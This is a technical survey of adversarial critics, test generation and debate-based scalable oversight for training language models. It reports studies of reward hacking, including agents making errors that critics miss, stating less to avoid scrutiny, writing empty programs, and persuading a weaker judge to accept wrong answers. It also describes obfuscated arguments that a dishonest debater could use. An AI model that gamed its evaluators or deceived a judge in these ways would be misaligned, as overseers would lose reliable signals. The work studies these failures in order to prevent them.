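Let $s$ be the prompt, $a$ the agent's output and $C(s)$ the set of requirements that the output should meet. For a biography, each requirement is that a particular claim is true. The checker returns $R(s,a,c)=1$ if the output meets requirement $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. The output is correct only if it meets every requirement, which makes the product of all these results 1. Since every result is 0 or 1, the product equals the smallest of them:

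$$\prod_{c\in C(s)}R(s,a,c)=\min_{c\in C(s)}R(s,a,c)$$

For example, if the results are 1, 1, 0 and 1, both sides are 0. A single failed requirement decides the verdict, so a checker directed to that requirement would need only one check.

The critic's job is to know where to look. Its policy $\pi_c$ reads the prompt and the output and picks a requirement, possibly at random. The average result over its picks can't be lower than the smallest result. The two are equal if the critic always picks a failed requirement when there is one. The critic that is worst for the agent therefore turns the average into the minimum, and it can do so for each output separately because it reads the output first. The agent's goal, which is to maximize the share of fully correct outputs, becomes

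$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi_c}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_c(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,c)\big]$$

This is the minimax objective of the conveyor-belt robot, except that the adversary chooses a requirement instead of a pile of objects.

The two goals are equivalent only if the critic finds a fault in every faulty output, and training may not produce such a critic. The objective also gives no partial credit, so under a perfect critic, a biography with one false claim earns 0, the same as a biography with ten.

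### How the agent and the critic learn

In each round of training, the agent writes several outputs for every prompt. The critic names possible faults in each output, and the checker tests them. An output counts as good if the checker confirms none of the faults, and as bad otherwise. The agent then learns from pairs made up of a good output $a^+$ and a bad output $a^-$ for the same prompt. The algorithm, direct preference optimization, minimizes

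$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The loss falls as the good output becomes more likely than it was under the reference policy and the bad output less likely. At first the two policies are identical and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good output and halves that of the bad one, the loss with $\beta=0.1$ falls to 0.63.

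The critic learns from the same formula. It proposes several faults for each output, and the formula counts the confirmed ones as good and the rest as bad, so the critic gains nothing by reporting false faults. The algorithm then updates both reference policies and starts the next round.

This scheme needs at least one good and one bad output for the same prompt. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model in the experiments made about 12 false claims per eight-sentence biography. A perfect critic would have rejected nearly everything the model wrote, leaving no pairs to learn from, so a critic that misses some faults may be more useful early in training. Mian Wu and colleagues had the critic name four faults per biography and two per program. They note that naming more would require more checks and leave fewer outputs that pass.

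A critic could earn reward by naming a false claim that the biography doesn't contain, so the checker first tests whether the sentence the critic pointed to makes the claim, and only then compares the claim with Wikipedia. For programs, the critic supplies an input, and the checker runs both the agent's program and a reference solution on it. If their outputs differ, the checker confirms the fault, unless the reference solution can't process the input.

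In one example, the agent wrote a function for resizing a drawing canvas, but the function always returned a blank canvas. The untrained critic tested it on an empty canvas, so the test missed the error. The trained critic exposed the error by enlarging a filled canvas from 2 by 2 to 3 by 3 pixels.

### A biography with three false claims

Suppose the agent writes a biography with 20 claims, 3 of which are false. The biography is not fully correct, so its reward should be 0. The table compares ways of checking the biography, assuming the checker makes no mistakes. The critic's accuracy is the probability that it names a false claim.

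| Method | Checks | Chance of finding a false claim | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 20 claims** | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| **One claim at random** | 1 | 15% | 0.85 |
| **Four claims at random** | 4 | 51% | 0.49 |
| **One claim from a critic with 40% accuracy** | 1 | 40% | 0.60 |
| **One claim from a critic with 80% accuracy** | 1 | 80% | 0.20 |

The more accurate critic finds a false claim more often with one check than random choice does with four. But every method that can miss the false claims makes the biography seem more correct than it is, and this error is larger with a weaker critic.

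The same is true of the average over many biographies. If a share $p$ of them are fully correct and the critic finds a fault in a share $q$ of the others, the average reward is

$$p+(1-p)(1-q)$$

The second term is the overstatement. With $p=0.1$ and $q=0.8$, the average reward is 0.28, almost three times the true share of correct biographies. If the agent then learns to make errors that the critic tends to miss, and $q$ drops to 0.4, the reward rises to 0.64 although no more biographies are correct. Preventing this reward hacking is the main reason to keep training the critic alongside the agent.

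### Results on biographies

Mian Wu and colleagues used 120 people from a collection of Wikipedia biographies for training and 50 for testing. The agent and the critic started from the same language model. The table compares eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. ArmoRM is a reward model, and FactTune-FS is a training method that checks every claim. Precision is the share of claims that are correct.

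| | Correct claims | False claims | Precision | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| **ArmoRM** | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| **FactTune-FS** | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| **RLAC** | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC needed 5.7 times fewer checks than FactTune-FS. With 120 people, ten biographies of each and four claims checked per biography, one round takes 4,800 checks, and RLAC's total corresponds to 16 rounds. Checking all of the roughly 30 claims in each biography would take about 36,000 checks per round. For four-sentence biographies, which contain fewer claims, the reduction was smaller, at 4.4 times. These figures exclude the computation for running and training the critic.

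RLAC's lead in precision is less certain than its reduction in checks. Fifty biographies contain only about 1,400 claims, so a difference of 0.022 is less than two standard errors, even if the claims are treated as independent. The results for the smaller Qwen3-4B are more convincing because they cover three training runs, in which RLAC averaged 0.831 (standard deviation 0.016) and FactTune-FS averaged 0.793 (standard deviation 0.017). On texts about medical conditions, also with 50 test topics, RLAC scored 0.955 and FactTune-FS 0.945. RLAC therefore probably matches exhaustive checking with far fewer checks, and it may be slightly more accurate.

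Early in training, precision dipped from 0.653 to 0.641. Mian Wu and colleagues attribute this to the untrained critic, which often named minor errors or none at all. The checker matters even more, because when they replaced its verdicts with random ones, Qwen3-4B scored 0.607 after training, slightly below its 0.619 before training.

Mian Wu and colleagues also tested whether the critic has to keep learning. With Qwen3-4B, precision was 0.825 with a fixed critic, slightly higher than the 0.817 with a trained one. They call the fixed critic's score superficial because the agent wrote fewer facts. It made 17.8 correct claims per biography, compared with 21.6 under the trained critic and 19.6 before training.

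The fixed critic also cut false claims by 69%, from 12.1 to 3.8, while losing only 9% of the correct ones, so "superficial" seems too harsh. The trained critic's advantage is that it made the agent more informative as well as more accurate. The result does show a weakness in the objective. Because it penalizes false claims but doesn't reward true ones, an agent can satisfy any critic by filling its eight sentences with vague praise.

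### Results on programs

For programming, Mian Wu and colleagues used RLAC to train two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a language model for code, on 2,000 problems. The comparison methods used the full set of about 22,000, so RLAC had 9% of their data. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over nine benchmark scores.

| | Before training | Reward model | All available tests | RLAC |
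|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base version** | 50.8 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| **Instruction-tuned version** | 55.1 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.6 |

RLAC has the highest average for both versions, but it beats training on all available tests by less than one point and does worse on some of the benchmarks. The comparison doesn't include the other methods trained on the same 2,000 problems, so it is unclear how much of the saving in data is due to the critic. RLAC also ran 97.5% fewer tests, but Mian Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this saves little money because running a test on a program is cheap.

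RLAC still relied indirectly on the existing tests, because Mian Wu and colleagues kept only reference solutions that passed the tests supplied with the problems. These solutions came from the instruction-tuned model, so the agent was learning partly from programs written by a closely related model. This does not seem to explain the gain, because reference solutions from OpenAI's GPT-4o gave almost the same average, 56.5.

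Over three rounds, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The fixed critic's later tests were mostly small variations on earlier ones. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, the agent solved 92.1% with the fixed critic and 93.3% with the trained one. This is a difference of only two problems, so the drop in the fixed critic's success rate is better evidence for continuing to train the critic.

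Mian Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the tests behind their reference solutions contain errors and that their main experiments cover only two kinds of task. They expect the method to extend to stories and scientific text. But a critic's complaint that a story's ending is weak cannot be checked against an encyclopedia or reference program, so a judge would have to assess it.

### Training a test writer on harder programs

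RLAC's critic doesn't have to produce a program's correct output, because the reference solution supplies it. Programmers who need tests usually have no such solution. In *ATGEN*, Qingyao Li, Xinyi Dai and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model to write complete tests, each with an input and the correct output. Their method, ATGen, rewards the model for giving the right output, exposing a fault in the program and following the required format. The reward for exposing a fault counts only if the output is right, which is checked against a known correct solution during training.

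The test writer trains on a pool of faulty programs that becomes harder as the test writer improves. The pool starts with 16,822 programs written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Once the test writer can expose the fault in a program, ATGen has GPT-4o-mini attempt the same problem several more times. If one of these attempts passes the test writer's latest test but fails at least one human-written test, ATGen replaces the old program with it.

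The programs become harder only because ATGen selects those whose faults the test writer misses. GPT-4o-mini doesn't learn during this process, and its prompt doesn't ask for faulty code. Qingyao Li and colleagues also tried asking for programs with subtle errors. A test writer trained on those programs exposed 32.7% of faults, compared with 36.2% for one trained on natural mistakes. Li's team suggests that deliberate errors are too unlike the ones models make.

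The table shows results on 911 faulty programs that the test writer had not trained on. UTGen is an earlier method that trains a test writer to imitate examples. All the methods except GPT-4-turbo use models with 7 billion parameters.

| | Expected output correct | Output correct and fault exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B before training** | 26.6% | 14.4% |
| **UTGen** | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| **GPT-4-turbo** | 41.2% | 23.4% |
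| **Reinforcement learning on fixed programs** | 71.6% | 34.0% |
| **ATGen** | 74.4% | 37.0% |

ATGen exposed more than twice as many faults as UTGen, but most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The harder programs added three percentage points, or 27 of 911 programs, which could be due to chance. Nearly two thirds of ATGen's tests exposed no fault. It exposed 21% of the faults in the hardest third of the programs.

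The inputs most likely to expose a fault are often unusual cases whose correct output is hard to work out. In a variant without the harder programs, Qingyao Li and colleagues rewarded the test writer for finding a revealing input even if its expected output was wrong. The share of revealing inputs rose to 63%, but only 45% of the expected outputs were correct. When they rewarded only revealing inputs with correct expected outputs, 48% of inputs were revealing and 68% of expected outputs were correct. About 30% of usable tests exposed a fault under either reward, so the gain in revealing inputs was offset by the loss in correct outputs.

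The tests are still good enough to help choose between programs. Qingyao Li and colleagues had a model write several solutions to each problem, then picked the one that passed the most out of ten generated tests. The chosen program was correct for 30.7% of problems with UTGen's tests, 35.0% with ATGen's, and 38.3% with human-written tests.

Newer methods also train the program writer. *Code-A1* (2026) rewards one model for passing tests and another for writing tests that expose defects. It requires a fixed number of tests per answer, because the test writer could otherwise learn to write just one trivial test. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the problem that ATGen faced into two training stages. Their test writer first learns to write tests that agree with a reference solution, then to target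 the program writer's current failures.

### When one model writes and scores

A model that evaluates answers doesn't have to be an adversary. Developers can instead reward it for scoring accurately, so that it earns as much for recognizing a correct answer as for recognizing a wrong one. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, train a single language model to write programs and to score them. At each step, the model writes four solutions to a problem, and tests determine which are correct. The model then compares solutions in pairs and gives each a score, which the algorithm rescales to between 0 and 1. The two tasks have a joint objective:

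$$J=J_{\text{write}}+\lambda J_{\text{score}}$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight, set to 1 in the experiments. The model earns a writing reward of 1 for a program that passes all the tests. For scoring solutions A and B, it earns

$$r_{\text{score}}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}}\mathbb{1}\big(|v_i-y_i|\le 0.2\big)\,\big(1-|v_i-y_i|\big)$$

where $v_i$ is the model's score for solution $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it isn't. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the score is within 0.2 of the truth and 0 otherwise.

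The limit of 0.2 prevents what Singh and colleagues call the "safe bet" collapse. Without it, a model that scored every solution 0.5 would always earn 0.5, the same as its average from guessing 0 or 1 at random. With the limit, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, so the model has to give scores closer to 0 or 1 to earn a reward. In a version that scored one solution at a time, leaving out the limit also made the model worse at writing programs.

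A second collapse affects the programs. If the model also earns reward for scoring pairs of wrong solutions, it can write empty programs and correctly score them all 0. Suppose it solves a hard problem 20% of the time and earns an average of 0.7 for scoring its serious attempts, for a total of 0.9. If it wrote only empty programs, it would lose the 0.2 for solving the problem but earn the full 1 for scoring, for a total of 1.

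Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the scorer only on pairs that include at least one correct solution. A model that writes only empty programs then has no pairs to score and earns 0. They describe the collapse as a known risk of joint training but don't report how often it occurs or how far it goes without the remedy. A drawback of the remedy is that the scorer never trains on two wrong solutions, the most common kind of pair on hard problems. An empty program paired with a correct one would still be easy to score, although a model that writes one forgoes the chance of a writing reward.

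An adversarial critic gives the agent no such reason to write empty programs. In RLAC, an empty program fails almost any test, so the critic wins and the agent loses. Rewarding the discovery of faults can still lead to empty answers when the requirements cover only what the agent chooses to state. The agent then does better by stating less, which leaves the critic less to attack, as it did when it wrote fewer facts for the fixed critic. Rewarding accurate scores can lead to empty answers for the opposite reason, because it rewards obvious failures.

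With the remedies in place, joint training worked well. Singh and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters and had it choose among 16 of its own solutions to each problem. On LiveCodeBench-v5, a set of 279 programming problems, the chosen solution was correct for 53.9% of problems, compared with 47.4% for a model trained to score solutions one at a time. Scoring solutions one at a time often fails to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. In one example, an untrained scorer gave full marks to 12 of 16 solutions when only 4 were correct.

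Learning to score also made the model better at writing code. Its first attempts were correct more often than those of a model trained only to write, by 2.9 percentage points on LiveCodeBench-v5 and 8.7 on CodeContests. Both models had eight outputs per problem, and the jointly trained model used four for writing and four for scoring.

In V1, tests decide whether a program is correct, so the model can't raise its writing reward by scoring itself generously. Without such tests, joint training can fail. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an "always-yes" collapse, in which a model that sets its own reward becomes more lenient instead of writing better answers. In a *CoVerRL* (2026) experiment that treated the most common answer among several attempts as the correct one, the scorer came to reject every solution, and the accuracy of the model's final answers after self-correction fell from about 45%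 to nearly zero. *CoVerRL* avoids this by training the scorer on equal numbers of solutions labeled correct and incorrect. It also uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the balance.

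## The theory of debate between an agent and a critic

When only a judge can settle a critic's complaint, the judge may know less about the subject than the agent or the critic. For such cases, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models argue the question in front of the judge.

Both models see the question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Debates take place only during training, and afterwards the model can answer directly.

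The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather, because the debate follows a single line of argument and a model that abandons it loses. If both models pick their strongest reply at every turn, this line shows how the whole argument would have ended.

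Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it classified 59.4% of the images correctly. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't. The debaters chose their moves by searching through 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge, rather than by learning to play. The result therefore shows that strong play can help a weak judge, but not that training produces strong play.

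### Narrowing a claim to one step

In a small version of an example from Irving and colleagues, an agent claims that there are 19 prime numbers from 1 to 64, when there are 18. The judge can add, and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test all 64. In every round, the agent splits the range in half and states a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to the one it is defending. The critic then disputes one half.

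| Round | Range in dispute | Agent's count | True count | Agent's counts for the two halves | Critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 2 | 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 3 | 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 4 | 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 5 | 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 51–52 |
| 6 | 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 51 |

The agent eventually claims that 51 is prime. The judge divides 51 by 3, gets 17, and declares the critic the winner. Splitting the counts differently would not have saved the agent, because if the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too. If the agent had started with 18, it could have given correct counts throughout, and the critic would have ended up disputing a true statement.

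The judge needed six additions and one test. A range of $2^{100}$ numbers, far too many for any computer to test, would take only 100 rounds. But the critic had to know in every round which half was wrong. A critic that chose halves at random would have had a 1 in 64 chance of reaching 51.

### What the complexity result requires

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Deciding whether a range contains at least a given number of primes is in PSPACE, because a computer can test the numbers one at a time and store only a running total.

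Irving and colleagues show that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate of polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. Let $H$ be the judge's verdict on a question $q$ after statements $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}$, with 1 meaning yes. By a textbook theorem, the judge can be chosen so that the answer to $q$ is yes exactly when

$$\exists x_0\ \forall x_1\ \exists x_2\ \cdots\ \exists x_{n-1}:\ H(q,x_0,x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})=1$$

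The first debater has a winning strategy exactly when it has an opening statement such that, whatever the second replies, the first has a further statement, and so on until the judge says yes. A polynomial-time judge with no debaters can answer only the questions it can work out itself, but a single debater lets it also confirm answers that have a short proof.

The judge does not need to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which one debater writes out a whole calculation and the other points to a single step as wrong. If the calculation uses about a million logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate is in dispute and three more to check it.

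All of this assumes optimal play, meaning each debater makes the best possible statement at every turn, however much computation that takes. In the example about primes, the critic must know the true count for any range the agent mentions. Irving and colleagues don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE, and they call the result an analogy. The result also allows a different judge for each problem, so it doesn't show that people judge well enough. For example, people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe.

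Irving and colleagues also worry that two debaters might both become honest during training and then lose the ability to expose lies. One could then start lying again and win for a while. Adversarial training can cycle like this in much simpler games.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges, mostly about physics problems. They found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For instance, a debater could use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, they let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement. With AI debaters, a saved copy of the model could play the teammate's part.

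They found no remedy for the obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step. Their simplest recipe uses formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. The debater can defend each claim in the same way with a new uncertain statement, which gives four claims, again with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each is equally likely to be the false one. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

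A more concrete example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but a dishonest debater can still call it prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that no range contains one. To find a false claim, the critic would have to factor the number, and much of today's encryption relies on that being infeasible. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this argument, but as far as they could tell, they could build ones that are harder to spot for every physics question they had studied.

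The judge also cannot reject every long argument that might contain a hidden flaw, because an honest argument may also have many steps that all need to be right. A dishonest critic can then insist that one of those steps is probably wrong without saying which. Checking a single step rarely helps the judge tell an honest argument from a dishonest one, since almost all the steps in the dishonest argument are correct too. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater.

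Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers in a class called MA. These answers have a proof short enough to write out in full and check in polynomial time, with some use of randomness. The goal had been for debaters to establish a conclusion by exploring a small part of an argument too large to write out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops this goal. The honest debater in its protocol can win with limited computation, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument.

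### Prover-estimator debate

A critic may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to locate the error. The agent, called the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic, called the estimator, gives a probability that the true answer is yes.

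In each round, the prover splits the current claim into subclaims and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then chooses which subclaim to pursue and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. When the prover splits that subclaim in the next round, the estimator's probabilities for the new parts imply a new probability for the subclaim. The prover gains if the estimate moves in the direction the prover predicted and loses if it moves the other way. In the last round, a human verdict replaces the new estimate.

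The rounds count down from $d$ to 0, and the prover's expected reward in round $k$ is

$$r_k=\rho^{-k}\,a_k\,(v_k-p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the old probability and $v_k$ is the new one or the final verdict. The prover sets $a_k$ to 1 if it thinks $p_k$ is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The number $\rho$ measures how delicate an argument may be. Because the factor $\rho^{-k}$ grows as $k$ falls, an honest prover that catches an inconsistent estimator late in the debate recovers everything it lost earlier. The prover also receives $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's.

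Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true, and neither model can tell which one is false. An ordinary critic would pick the false one only a tenth of the time. The estimator instead gives each subclaim a 90% probability and adds that exactly one is false, which is consistent with rejecting the main claim. Suppose the prover then picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low, and a person determines whether it is true. The prover gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing from the obfuscation.

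Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first, completeness, covers an honest prover that can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument. Its expected payoff is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator, however powerful. The second, soundness, covers every prover, honest or not. There is always an estimator of comparable computing power that limits the prover's average payoff to

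$$\mathbb{E}[V]\ \le\ \frac{P(\text{prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computation. A prover that is right 70% of the time can therefore earn little more than 70% of what honesty would guarantee.

### Which arguments are stable

An argument is $\rho$-stable if shifting each subclaim's probability by at most $\varepsilon$ from its true value changes the probability of the conclusion by at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Suppose the claim is that most of 60 studies show a drug to be effective, and 40 of them do. At least 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Reversing 10 of the 40 at random changes each one's probability by a quarter and is certain to reverse the conclusion, so $\rho=4$. If only 31 studies favored the drug, a single error would be enough, and $\rho$ would be 31. For a proof with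 60 steps that all have to be right, $\rho$ is 60.

Without stability, a dishonest estimator could deny a true claim by doubting every part of it slightly, and no single estimate would be wrong enough to earn the prover much. Stability also affects how many debates training requires, since a useful signal takes on the order of $\rho^d$ debates. With three rounds, that is 64 debates for the 40 favorable studies and 216,000 for the proof.

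Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by making its argument unstable. But an honest prover also loses if its only argument is unstable. The protocol therefore rejects both these honest arguments and the obfuscated ones that Barnes and Christiano couldn't distinguish from them. This is safer than accepting both, but it rules out many long proofs. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a computer proof checker instead.

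Soundness is also a weaker guarantee in practice than the term may suggest. It holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Raising the number of subclaims per round from two to ten multiplies the bound on the estimator's size by about 84 million. Most importantly, the proof builds the estimator with a procedure that needs the correct answer to every subclaim, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody could run it. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't show that training will find one. The main theorem in the original 2025 preprint also contained an error, which a July 2026 version corrects with a new definition of stability.

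*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), three of whose four authors worked on that correction, presents a simpler protocol. The critic first calculates how delicate the agent's argument is, and the agent loses at once if $\rho$ is above the limit. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. For the drug, it picks one of the 40 studies said to be favorable. If the majority claim is false, at least 10 of those studies are not favorable, so the critic has at least a 25% chance of picking one that isn't. Over three rounds with $\rho=4$, it has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and repeating the debate about 190 times raises that chance to 95%.

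This guarantee holds for every individual question, and the critic's strategy doesn't depend on how the agent plays. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only to obtain verdicts can do substantially better, so the stability requirement is more than a weakness of one protocol. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which uses a single prover and no critic, relies on a special case of the same requirement in one of its two settings.

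### A test with small language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate, using questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages of several thousand words. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and judged the final subclaims by majority vote.

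Training updated the estimator after every iteration, using the squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's verdicts as the loss. It updated the prover after every fifth iteration, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Training lasted up to 100 iterations, so the prover had at most 20 updates.

Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Longer runs with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters went no better, and the larger model took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%.

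Guan and Hou conclude that the models converged to degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. They attribute this to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, not to scale. But in their measurements, the prover's KL divergence from its starting point was almost flat, so the prover had barely changed and hadn't learned to exploit anything. The incoherent subclaims look more like the limits of a small model than like a strategy.

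The experiment also didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The prover couldn't reliably answer its own subclaims or produce stable arguments, and Guan and Hou trained the estimator to be accurate, not to minimize the prover's reward. They say their results don't refute the theory, and they list the small models and shallow debates among their limitations. They didn't test obfuscated arguments. They also describe two simpler methods for comparison but don't report their answer accuracies, so the results don't show whether debate did worse than ordinary training.

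A structural mismatch is still possible, because the soundness proof gives no usable way to train the estimator. Such a mismatch need not affect every kind of debate. Li and colleagues note that large-scale training in mathematics has used a debate-like scheme in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. To better test their own claim, Guan and Hou propose first making sure that the judge's verdicts are consistent and the subclaims coherent, then training the estimator until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training the two models together. If the prover still failed to learn, model size and noisy rewards would be much less likely explanations.

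## Experiments that train language models by debate

The theory of debate assumes debaters that always find the strongest reply. Real models have to learn to argue, and training teaches them to use whatever arguments persuade the judge, honest or not.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first debate training that made a judge more accurate. They used QuALITY, the same reading test as Guan and Hou. Two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 read a short story. One had to defend the right answer to a question about it, and the other the most tempting wrong answer. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in the answer it defended.

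After debate training, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. When Arnesen and colleagues instead trained a model to argue for an assigned answer with no opponent, the judge's accuracy did not improve. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before training, while the model trained without an opponent quoted fewer.

Rebuttal contributed little to the gain. Averaged over training, the judge was right in 77% of debates and in 68% of cases with only one speaker. It was right in 75% of cases when it read arguments for both answers from speakers who never saw each other's arguments. So about seven of the nine points seem to come from hearing both sides. The experiment assigned each debater its answer, so it could test whether debate helps a judge but not whether an agent learns to give better answers.

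### Training an agent on a judge's verdicts

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind let the agent find its own answers to mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students. They kept the known answers out of debate training and used them only to measure the results.

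The agent reasons privately and then writes a solution. The critic reads the solution, also reasons privately, and writes a short critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The agent's reward $r$ is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is $1-r$.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles, under different prompts, and learns from both. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge solve the validation problems itself, it got 66.7% right. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of training.

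They compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge reads the solution without a critique, and with RLVR on the known answers.

To detect reward hacking, they measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the ground truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here the judge accepts $a$ of the correct answers and rejects $b$, and accepts $c$ of the wrong answers and rejects $d$. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

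Suppose the agent answers 70 of 100 problems correctly, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones. The MCC is then 0.53. Later in training, the agent still answers 70 correctly, but it has learned to sound convincing, so the judge accepts 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones. The agent's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.96, while the MCC falls to 0.20. The share of right verdicts falls only from 81% to 72%, because a judge that accepts nearly everything is usually right when most answers are correct.

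Much the same happened in the RLAIF runs. The reward kept rising and the MCC kept falling, while the agent's accuracy rose and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy leveled off near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge reads the solution alone** | 3 | 72.6% |
| **Judge also reads a critique** | 4 | 74.7% |
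| **Known answers** | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the known answers:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 0.45$$

This percentage is uncertain because its denominator depends on a single RLVR run. If the true peak with known answers were at the lower end of its 95% interval, 75.85%, the same gain would be about two thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats multiple answers to the same problem as independent.

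They consider the stable accuracy more important than the two extra points, which seems right because a developer without the answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. The RLAIF agent reaches 72.6% only if someone happens to stop its training at the right moment.

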